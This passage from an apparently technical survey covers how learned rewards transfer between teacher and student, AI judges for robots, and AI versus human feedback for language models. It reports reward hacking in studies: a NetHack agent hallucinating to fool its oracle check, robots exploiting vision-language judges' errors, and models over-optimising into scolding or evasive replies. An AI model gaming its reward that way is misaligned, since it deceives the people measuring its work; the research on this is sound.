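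Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose an agent can reach its goal directly or by way of one extra stop, and the reward is changed to add 90 points for reaching the stop and subtract 100 on the next step. For a teacher with a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel because the later loss counts as 90. A student with a factor of 0.95 counts the loss as 95, so the changes lower the value of the detour by 5 points. Larger amounts would produce a larger distortion.

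A developer can also introduce this error while inferring the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that if the developer assumes a slightly wrong discount factor for the teacher, the inferred reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward. A wrong guess about how randomly the teacher acts does far less harm, because it only rescales the reward. Sensitivity to the discount factor is a problem because, as the 2023 paper notes, developers choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and it is often hard to work out afterwards which one produced a given policy.

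### Signals that reveal more than behaviour

These results concern rewards that a developer infers from a teacher's actions, but the teacher's comparisons can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length determine the reward of every possible move, given unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A teacher's comparisons of "gamble, good state" with "gamble, bad state" directly distinguish the outcome-blind reward from the outcome-based one.

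Noise in the teacher's choices is useful because how often the teacher prefers one item shows how much better that item is. A teacher that always picks the better item reveals only the order, which may not be enough to determine the best action. Suppose the good state has a reward of 2, the safe action 0.9 and the bad state 0, and a gamble leads to the good or bad state with equal probability. Lowering the good state's reward to 1 leaves the order unchanged, but the gamble's average reward falls from 1 to 0.5, so the safe action becomes the better choice. This is a reason to collect a judge's probabilities and not just its verdicts, as long as the probabilities reflect the size of the difference.

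Another way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. The reward then cannot vary with the outcome, so it cannot be redistributed. But if the true reward is 2 for the good state and 0 for the bad one, the developer has to learn a reward of 1 for the gamble. That reward fits the teacher perfectly but fails when the odds change.

### Learning from several teachers

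A second teacher can supply the missing information. If it trained on the same reward in the world where the bad state is 90% likely, its choices would reveal $0.1x + 0.9y$, relative to the reward for the safe action. Together with the first teacher's choices, this gives two equations for $x$ and $y$. For rewards that depend only on the situation and the action, Cao and colleagues prove that the choices of two teachers with the same reward can determine it up to a constant if the teachers have different discount factors or trained in sufficiently different worlds.

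*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in terms of potentials. The method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first world and another in the second can produce the same false reward in both. Both teachers would then fit the false reward just as well as the true one.

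*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a developer can compute. Each action in each situation gives one equation. The unknowns are the two teachers' value functions, which contain $2n$ numbers if there are $n$ situations. One overall constant always remains unknown, so the teachers determine the rest of the reward if and only if $2n-1$ of the equations are independent. The task becomes easier if the developer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of a few given features.

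No number of teachers is enough to identify the true reward if part of the world, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. A bonus for sunny days would not alter any teacher's behaviour, so behaviour cannot reveal it. Missing that bonus is harmless as long as the student cannot affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore also study the less demanding question of when a reward that fits two teachers will produce the best policy in a third world, even if it is not the true reward.

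The test assumes that the developer knows each teacher's exact probabilities. Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), show that passing it does not guarantee transfer when the developer has only recordings of the teachers' behaviour. They measure how different the teachers' worlds are, instead of only checking whether those worlds differ enough in principle. With two teachers from sufficiently different worlds, they can guarantee transfer to any dynamics. They also give conditions under which one teacher is enough for small changes in dynamics. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's negative result because rewards in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's setting cannot depend on the outcome.

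An AI teacher's policy is optimal only in the world where it trained, so moving the finished teacher to a second world does not provide the second teacher these theorems require. Somebody has to train another system there on the same reward, and anyone able to do that probably has the reward already. The theorems are more useful to an outsider who can observe several systems that one developer trained on the same reward in different settings.

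### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them. A reward and a hundred times that reward differ greatly as numbers but rank policies identically. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost equal as numbers but rank policies in opposite orders. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, introduced EPIC, a distance that avoids this problem by ignoring differences due to potential shaping and scale. STARC, a later distance by Skalse and colleagues, also ignores differences due to redistribution.

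To compute a STARC distance between two rewards, Skalse and Abate first replace each reward with the smallest version that shaping and redistribution can produce, measured by the sum of its squared entries. They then scale both versions to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For almost all pairs of rewards it is close to 0.5, meaning that they are essentially unrelated. If one of the rewards is the true one, the distance also gives upper and lower bounds on how much true reward an agent can lose in the worst case by pursuing the other.

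This guarantee holds only for one set of dynamics and one discount factor. The outcome-blind and outcome-based rewards have a STARC distance of 0 when the good and bad states are equally likely, and of 1 when the bad state is 90% likely. EPIC does not use the dynamics, so its distance between these rewards is above zero in both cases. But its guarantee weakens if the student often makes moves that were rare in the sample used to compute the distance. Both measures require the true reward for comparison, so they are useful in simulated worlds but not for checking a reward model against what people want from a summary.

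### A student with different concepts

All these results assume that the teacher and student divide the world into the same situations. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered an agent that replaces its model of the world while its goal is still defined in terms of the old model. A student faces the same problem if its teacher's reward refers to concepts the student does not have.

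De Blanc worked with small models, each consisting of a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. He proposed translating each new state into a mixture of old ones and giving it the average value of that mixture. He looked for a translation for which acting and then translating gives nearly the same result as translating and then acting, and he measured the mismatch using KL divergence.

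Suppose the teacher's model of the corridor has three squares, A, B and C, and its goal gives 1 point for being in C, but the student's better sensors distinguish four positions. No exact translation exists, because crossing the corridor takes the student three steps and the teacher two. A plausible compromise would treat the first position as A, the second as one third A and two thirds B, the third as two thirds B and one third C, and the fourth as C. The four positions are then worth 0, 0, 1/3 and 1. The fourth position is still worth the most, but the student now gets some reward for stopping one step short of it.

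This approach uses only how states behave, which is not always enough. If the student can distinguish a diamond from a glass copy that behaves identically in its model, the dynamics do not determine which one the teacher's reward was for. De Blanc's method also requires both models as explicit lists of states, which neural networks do not provide.

### From small worlds to language models

A language model that writes a single answer avoids two of these dangers. Adding a token to a text has the same result for every student, so the dynamics don't change, and developers usually give the reward at the end without discounting it. If the teacher is optimal, its token log-ratios amount to the true reward plus potential shaping, where the potentials are the teacher's own values. These potentials cancel when the log-ratios are summed over the whole text. But Feng and colleagues ignore the log-ratios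 of later tokens as a shortcut, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero, so the potentials no longer cancel.

An agent that searches the web is more exposed to this problem. The log-ratio gives the decision to search a single credit, based on how well searches turned out on average with the teacher's search tool. Like the outcome-blind reward for the gamble, this credit is the same however the search turns out. A student with a much worse search tool would still receive it, even where the true reward would favour answering directly.

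The unknown constant for each prompt is harmless when a model has no influence over its prompts, but in a conversation each reply affects what the user writes next. If a developer takes a teacher trained on single answers and adds up its log-ratios over a whole conversation, each reply is scored relative to what its prompt made possible, so the student gets no credit for leading the conversation toward prompts that allow better answers.

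The theorems also assume a finite list of situations, unlimited data and usually an optimal teacher. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a teacher's training covers almost none of them. Nobody could run Rolland and colleagues' test on a list of that size. Skalse and colleagues note that if the student's situations are very different from the teacher's, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to select some rewards over others that fit the data equally well. The negative theorems therefore show that the data alone cannot guarantee transfer, but not how often real networks learn a reward that fails to transfer.

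## Experiments in games and simulated robots, where the true goal is known

Games and simulators are useful for measuring how often this happens because the true reward is written in code. An experimenter can hide that reward from the student, train the student on a teacher's signal, and then use the true reward to check whether the student improved. Comparing this student with a second one trained directly on the true reward shows how much of any shortfall comes from the signal rather than the difficulty of the task.

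### A teacher that always goes the wrong way

Czarnecki and colleagues tested what a student can learn from a very bad teacher. Each student started in the middle of a corridor with a reward of 1 at the right end and −1 at the left. One teacher always went right and the other always went left. Some students copied the teacher's choices, while another received the true reward plus the change in the teacher's value estimate at each step, a form of potential shaping.

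With the good teacher, the copying students reached the best score very quickly. The student with the value-based reward was much slower, but it beat one that learned without a teacher. With the bad teacher, every copying method failed because it imitated a policy that walked straight to the penalty. The student with the value-based reward still learned. As with any potential-based shaping, misleading values could slow its learning but could not change which route was best.

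The paper is unclear about the bad teacher's values. The printed formula sets them equal to the good teacher's, but they are described in the text as adversarial. The algebra therefore supports the value-based reward more strongly than this experiment does.

Using a teacher's values is not always this safe. Czarnecki and colleagues also tried replacing the student's estimate of future reward with the teacher's, so that the student looked only one step ahead. This method guarantees a student at least as good as its teacher. That guarantee helps little if the teacher is the worst possible one, and the method failed in the corridor.

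Most real teachers are good but make mistakes. In 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted a quarter of a trained teacher's choices. Students that only copied the teacher improved at first, then got worse as they copied it closely enough to repeat its mistakes, and levelled off at 2 to 4 points. Students scored about 6.5 when they also learned from the true reward, and about 7 when they copied the teacher only where its value estimate was higher than their own. When the teacher was not corrupted, students that trained on situations they had reached themselves matched it in a third as many steps as students that trained on the teacher's runs.

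### Learning a reward by telling teacher and student apart

A student that receives the true reward can use a teacher's values to learn faster, but replacing the true reward altogether is harder. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) learned a reward from recordings of a teacher's behaviour. They trained a second network, the *discriminator*, to estimate the odds that an action came from the teacher rather than the student. The logarithm of those odds is the student's reward. The student and the discriminator train in turns until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the teacher's actions from the student's.

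Suppose the teacher and student reach a situation equally often, and the teacher takes a certain action there half the time and the student a fifth of the time. The correct odds that the action came from the teacher are 0.5 to 0.2, so the reward is $\log 2.5$, or about 0.9. On-policy distillation would give the same reward, but it needs the teacher's probabilities, while the discriminator needs only examples of behaviour. The discriminator has the same weakness as distillation. If unrestricted, it ends up representing the teacher's policy, so it keeps rewarding the teacher's old actions after a change in the world has made them useless.

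Fu and colleagues addressed this by restricting what the discriminator can learn. It compares the student's probability for an action with $e^f$, where

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ depends only on the current situation, and $h$ is a learned potential that accounts for any shaping. After training, the developer keeps $g$ as the reward and discards $h$. If the true reward also depends only on the situation, and each action in a given situation always has the same result, then under ideal training $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant.

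The experimenters first tested this in a maze. The teacher had learned to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall, and they then moved the wall so that the only way past was on the right. Students that trained from scratch on the restricted reward consistently reached the goal, while students with unrestricted rewards tried to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

The second test changed the student's body. The teacher was a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards, and the student was the same robot with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. A copy of the original policy scored −58.8 in this body. A student that trained on the restricted reward scored 130.3 by turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, a gait the teacher never used. This is strong evidence that the reward represented moving forwards rather than a particular way of moving.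 But a student with the same damaged body scored 315.5, more than twice as much, when it trained on the true reward.

The restriction can also lower performance when nothing changes. On a running task with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, the unrestricted method scored 1,840, slightly above the teacher's 1,811, while the restricted one scored 892.

### Why the final discriminator misjudges beginners

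The reward also depends on the student that the discriminator trained against, a problem that Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) identified in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. Late in training, that student behaves almost like the teacher, and the discriminator gradually loses its ability to recognise poor behaviour. The final discriminator is therefore least reliable on the poor behaviour that a new student starts with.

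To demonstrate this, they saved discriminators throughout a training run on HalfCheetah. They then trained another agent from scratch on the true reward and used each saved discriminator to score that agent's behaviour at every stage. The late discriminators gave higher rewards to the agent's poor early attempts than to its good later ones. Stale reward models for language have the reverse problem of scoring a student's later texts inaccurately.

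The proposed remedy is to average the rewards from discriminators saved every five rounds, so that some have been trained on the behavior of beginners and others on that of experts. The method also removes information about where an action leads from the discriminator's input, which makes the reward less dependent on the dynamics without basing it on situations alone. Luo, Cao and Yu tested the method on four simulated robots under varying gravity. They measured how often the learned reward matched the true reward on whether an update had improved the student. The two matched 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 29% to 61% for the restricted reward of Fu and colleagues. Guessing would give about 50%.

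Students trained with the new method performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward, but this result is sensitive to the strength of the filter. A weak filter leaves the reward tied to the old dynamics, while a strong one removes useful information. A developer who doesn't know the true reward has no obvious way to choose the right strength.

### Rewards that work on new objects

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, avoided the forgetting problem by changing what the discriminator compares. Their discriminator separates successful attempts from failed ones, a difference that doesn't disappear as the student improves. They also divided each task into stages, such as grasping an object, moving it to its goal and holding it still, and trained a discriminator for each stage. The reward is

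$$k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh(d_k)$$

where $k$ is the number of the current stage and $d_k$ is the output of that stage's discriminator. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the reward in stage 1 is always between 0.67 and 1.33, and in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. Reaching a later stage therefore always pays more, and the discriminator guides the robot within each stage.

New students then trained from scratch on objects not used to learn the reward. A reward learned on 74 household objects worked for picking up and placing 1,600 others, and a reward learned on 10 taps worked for turning 50 others. In both cases the students did about as well as students trained on rewards experts wrote by hand. For cabinet doors, with 4 in training and 6 in testing, the learned reward did worse than the hand-written one, which took more than 100 lines of code, but better than a simple reward for reaching each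 stage.

These rewards transfer well partly because the simulator provides information about the true goal throughout. It provides success and the current stage while the discriminators learn, and still provides the stage while new students train. When Mu and colleagues treated picking and placing as a single stage, the learned reward failed to train new students. A rival method that learned its reward only from recordings, with no chance to correct it in the simulator, had no success on any of the three tasks.

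Mu and colleagues suggest that a reward for approaching, grasping and moving an object might also work for a robot with a different hand, even where the two robots' actions don't correspond. Their main tests changed the objects but not the robot, so the experiment with the disabled four-legged robot is better evidence that a reward can transfer between bodies.

### A language model's preferences in NetHack

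In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, using the preferences of Llama 2, a language model from Meta that had never played it. The game sometimes displays short messages about events, such as finding a hidden door or killing a monster. The researchers gave Llama 2 about 500,000 pairs of messages from recorded games and asked which message in each pair suggested better play, allowing it to choose neither. They trained a reward model on the answers in the usual way, then trained the agent on its scores, setting low scores to zero and giving less reward each time a message was repeated.

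An agent trained only on the reward learned from Llama 2's preferences achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The prompt had asked Llama 2 to favour play that raises the score, so both rewards were aimed at the same goal. The agent trained on the score rushed down to dangerous levels and died early, while the one trained on Llama 2's preferences fought more monsters, gained experience and lived longer. Llama 2 favoured events that tend to lead to progress, such as opening a door, so the reward worked somewhat like a value function.

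A harder task gives 50 points for finding a character called the oracle, who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on this reward alone made no progress. With the language model's reward added, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a particular monster, kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stood peacefully near another monster until that monster looked like the oracle, and the program checking for success counted this as finding the oracle.

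The agent could exploit the loophole in the task's own reward only because it had learned survival skills from the other reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because the two rewards caused this behaviour only in combination. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the agent instead went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. Checking only the language model's preferences would probably not have revealed this difference.

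### Vision-language models as rewards for robots

Developers now use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge from video whether a robot has followed an instruction. An off-the-shelf model can provide a very poor reward signal. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot that was trained on such a model's judgments and earned more and more reward without ever completing its task. The model often marked the task as complete too early, and the robot learned to produce the situations that caused these errors.

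Specialised training helps considerably. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to rate robot videos from 1 to 5. Most available videos show successes, so they created examples of failure by cutting videos short or pairing them with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Other AI models wrote and checked these new labels, so the reward came partly from AI feedback.

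They then used the model's reward to improve a real robot arm on two tasks. They compared it with two other rewards, one from a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure and one from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Placing a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
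| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

There were so few trials that the 10-point gap between the human and RoboReward on the drawer task amounts to only two attempts, but RoboReward's advantage over the Gemini model is large on both tasks.

Unlike that robot, which could already do a little, the students in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) started from random behaviour, with a vision-language model providing the only reward. The model writes out its reasoning about what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Its training videos included robots drifting off course and footage played backwards, to teach it to recognise lost progress. Students succeeded on 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks, most of them simulated. With other models as the reward, including RoboReward, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they succeeded on fewer than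 10. The general-purpose models failed mainly because students learned to exploit their errors.

Newer general models are better judges, but accuracy still depends on the setting. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a success detector on 52,598 recorded attempts, about a fifth of them labelled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on new recordings of a familiar robot. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the same recordings using fewer images. On recordings from unfamiliar labs and robots, the detector's accuracy fell to 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model it was built from. Chen did not use the detector to train a robot, which would be a harder test because training pushes the student toward whatever the detector scores highly.

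### When success and failure rise together

In simulation, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of robots trained with it. Accuracy therefore helps in choosing between reward models, but average accuracy can hide a serious error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it on scores from Robometer, another specialised reward model. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures nearly unchanged.

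Robometer had passed the usual test, scoring a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise. It scored a success higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains how training can make both success and a particular error more common. Suppose a robot succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and achieves nothing 69% of the time, and a reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With the penalty's weight, $\beta$, at 1, multiplying each share by the exponential of its score and normalising gives 27%, 20% and 54%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common because it scores far higher than achieving nothing, though lower than success. With a much weaker penalty ($\beta$ at 0.05), success would rise to 90%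 and the wrong drawer would fall to 10%. More optimisation can therefore reduce this kind of error if the reward model scores success clearly higher.

Luo, Xu and colleagues then used this explanation to make a prediction about a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. From the untrained robot's attempts alone, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the decoy more often after training. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

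They also found a repair that needs no new labels. Before scoring an attempt, they redrew the video so that every object the instruction did not mention appeared in its original place, and opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The repair also helped on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on the original reward and 10.8% after training on the repaired one, compared with 8.3% for the untrained policy.

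Even in a simulator, researchers see such errors only if they count them. Robometer would have looked like a good reward if judged by success rate alone, just as the NetHack agent seemed to be exploring the dungeon when judged by the oracle task's success rate. Counting only the failed attempts that opened the wrong drawer still missed some errors, because an attempt that opened both drawers counted as a success. When Luo, Xu and colleagues counted every attempt that opened the wrong drawer, the rate rose by 15.7 points under Robometer instead of 10.9, and it rose by 5.0 points even with training on the true completion signal.

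## Trials that compare AI feedback with human feedback

In trials with language models, human raters judge the results instead of a simulator. In the cleanest design, researchers train two copies of one model in the same way, except that one learns from an AI system's preference labels and the other from human labels. New raters then say which copy's answers they prefer. The best-known trial of this kind, run at Google in 2023, found no significant difference on two tasks and an advantage for AI feedback on a third. Later work suggests that this result does not extend to every task, and that such trials are easy to misjudge when an AI system also does the scoring.

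### How Constitutional AI replaced human labels

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it usually complied. They then instructed the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and next to rewrite the answer without the harm. The model repeated these two steps four times for each answer, each time using a principle drawn at random from 16. Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

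In the next stage, which used AI feedback, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. An AI judge read the conversation, the two answers (marked A and B) and one of 16 principles for comparing them. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" became a soft label, which worked much better than recording only the winner. A reward model learned from these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and its scores were then used to train the fine-tuned model.

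In one version, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually named its choice in the reasoning, so the probabilities it then gave were close to 0% or 100%, and students trained on them gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the judge's ranking but discarded its confidence. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between two scores, while a 60% label corresponds to a gap of only 0.4.

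People still provided all the helpfulness labels, including those used to train the starting model, and wrote the principles, the worked examples shown to the judge, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and chose between pairs of replies. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels' source, because the instructions to workers also changed. Workers who supplied the human harmlessness labels had been asked to choose the less harmful answer, and they had often rewarded evasive replies like "I can't answer that". For the final test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one. This penalised the human-feedback model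 for behaviour its labels had encouraged. The result illustrates how much easier it is to revise 16 sentences than to collect tens of thousands of new labels, but it is weak evidence that an AI judge is better than a person with the same instructions.

The AI-feedback models also showed signs of over-optimisation. After too much training, they scolded users or ended most replies to harmful prompts with stock phrases telling users they were valued and cared for.

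### The same pairs with different labels

Lee and colleagues changed only the source of the labels. They took public datasets in which people had already compared pairs of texts, and had PaLM 2 L, the large version of Google's model, label the same pairs. They built all the students and reward models from PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small version. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully and replying harmlessly.

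Human raters ranked several models' answers to the same input, without ties. The table shows how often they preferred the answer from the model named first. The starting model is the student before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
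| AI feedback from a labeller of the student's size against starting model | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scores from a judge of the student's size against starting model | 74% | 66% |

Neither of the small gaps between AI and human feedback is statistically significant. For the harmlessness task, raters marked each reply as harmful or harmless on its own, because the two replies in many pairs were equally safe. They judged 64% of the starting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% after training with human feedback and 88% after training with AI feedback. The difference between human and AI feedback on this task is statistically significant.

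Both kinds of feedback made answers longer, and raters may prefer longer answers. When Lee and colleagues corrected for length, both students still beat the starting model. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after this correction. When they read the summaries, they noticed that the human-feedback student sometimes invented details, such as an author's age, while the AI-feedback student sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 examples did not confirm either pattern. Training on both kinds of labels was no better than training on human labels alone.

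A small labeller worked almost as well as a large one, which is more surprising than the parity between AI and human feedback. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label 78% of the time and PaLM 2 XS only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a student trained on the small model's labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large model's student, and the difference is not significant. The small model's extra errors may have been mostly noise, which averages out over many labels. Better labels probably do help, since in a separate test with just two students, the one whose labels agreed more with people won significantly more often.

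In 60% of comparisons, raters preferred the student trained directly on the small judge's scores to one trained with a reward model built from that judge's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses some information when it learns from the labels, and then becomes outdated as the student changes.

Agreement with existing human labels is also an imperfect guide to what people will think of the student. On harmlessness, PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels only 72% of the time, even with the best prompt. Yet people found the replies of the student trained on its labels safer than those of the student trained on human labels.

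### Did the gain come from a stronger teacher?

Many developers outside the large companies adopted AI feedback in 2023, and their models improved. They usually fine-tuned a student model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from GPT-4, a much stronger model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the second step might have helped only because it was the first to train the student on GPT-4's output.

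To test this, they used about 46,000 prompts and a range of pretrained models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Yi. Some students learned the usual way, from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and GPT-4's preferences on the rest. Others learned only by imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each student's answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older model.

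Training on GPT-4's preferences raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most student models first trained on GPT-3.5's answers. But student models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 also wrote the initial answers, training on its preferences brought little or no gain. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty may partly explain this. It multiplies the student's existing probability of giving each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Suppose a student gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 tries, and its reward is 2 points higher than any other answer's. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained student will still give it less than once in 1,000 tries. Imitation avoids this problem because the teacher writes out the excellent answer. Sharma and colleagues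 demonstrated this with a toy problem of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's typical answer was better than 80% of them and the student's was better than only 40%. A lower penalty would help in principle, but it would also let the student exploit errors in the learned reward.

The toy problem does not quite match the real experiment, where one answer in each pair came from the teacher, so good answers were present. Another result suggests that the choice of student model mattered far more than which model's pairs it trained on. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when it trained on preferences between answers in its own pairs, and 68.5% with pairs collected for Llama 7B. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's.

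Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback. People find it much easier to compare two long answers than to write one, so human preferences can contain information that human-written answers lack. For a language model, reading two answers and choosing may take more computation than writing one.

The closest reply to Sharma and colleagues comes from the results of Lee and colleagues, who started both of their main students from the same model, so a weak start cannot explain why AI labels did as well as human ones. In their direct-scoring run on helpful replies, the student started as a copy of its judge, so imitating the judge would have changed nothing, yet raters preferred the trained student 66% of the time. Sharma and colleagues studied a different situation, in which the teacher is far more capable than the student and a developer could just as well train the student to copy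 the teacher's answers.

### Judges that favour their own students

In Sharma and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4 wrote the example answers for training, supplied the preferences and evaluated the results. They deliberately used one model for preferences and evaluation, to train the student on the same standard they would use to evaluate it. But language models tend to favour their own writing, and a student that has imitated GPT-4's answers may write like GPT-4, so the evaluation may have favoured it.

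In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how far this favour extends. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained student model on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against one another.

In one of these contests, GPT-4o picked its own student as the winner 55.1% of the time, while Gemini picked that student 36.8% of the time. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's figure for its own student was 16.9% above the corresponding average. The *preference leakage score* is the mean of these two percentages, here 18.4%. The next table gives scores for students built from Mistral 7B, averaged over two sets of test questions.

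| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers (new prompts) | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

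In each of the last two rows, the other judge was a Gemini model of matching closeness. The favouritism barely weakens when it passes through an intermediate model, but it drops quickly between versions of a product. Part of that drop may be because the older judges were also weaker and perhaps less consistent. The table has no row for different families because the score already compares each judge with one from another company.

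A low score on this measure from one pair of judges doesn't rule out bias. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored close to zero as a pair, even though each was judging a student it had taught. They may have no bias, or they may share preferences and favour the same answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama as the other judge, the score for the pair with GPT-4o rose to 10.4%.

The judges could not pick out their own students' writing better than chance, which makes this bias harder to notice than a judge's preference for its own answers. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had was right 82% of the time. Much of the bias seems to come from surface features. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher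 on questions with no single right answer.

The score was 23.6% when the student imitated the judge's answers, but only 5.2% when it learned solely from the judge's preferences between other models' answers. The lower score is reassuring for AI feedback, but the difference casts doubt on Sharma and colleagues' comparison. A GPT-4 judge probably gives a larger bonus to students that copied GPT-4's answers than to students that trained on its preferences, so this bonus could account for some of the advantage they found for imitation. They used no human raters, who could have settled the matter.

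When two judges disagree, their scores are not enough to tell which one is biased, or whether one of the students is better. Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions and took the majority verdict. Gemini favoured its own students most relative to these verdicts, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. Human verdicts can also be used to test remedies. On pairs that people had already judged, GPT-4's errors favoured models trained on its outputs by 17.8 points. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial did not reduce this bias, which was then 18.3 points, but estimating the bias on similar examples and correcting for it lowered the figure to 7.3.

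On public leaderboards, an AI judge's bias toward itself and related models looks modest. AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, ranked that version one place higher than LMArena did, where people vote. It ranked three Vicuna models, which had learned from the GPT series, an average of 1.33 places higher. Four models are too few to say whether the bias toward itself or toward related models is larger.

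The trials by Lee and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues avoid this problem because people did the final rating, even though the judge and the student were closely related models in both trials. Human raters have weaknesses, such as a preference for length, and they follow whatever instructions they receive, but their preferences do not come from the model that supplied the labels.

### Taking more than a verdict from the teacher

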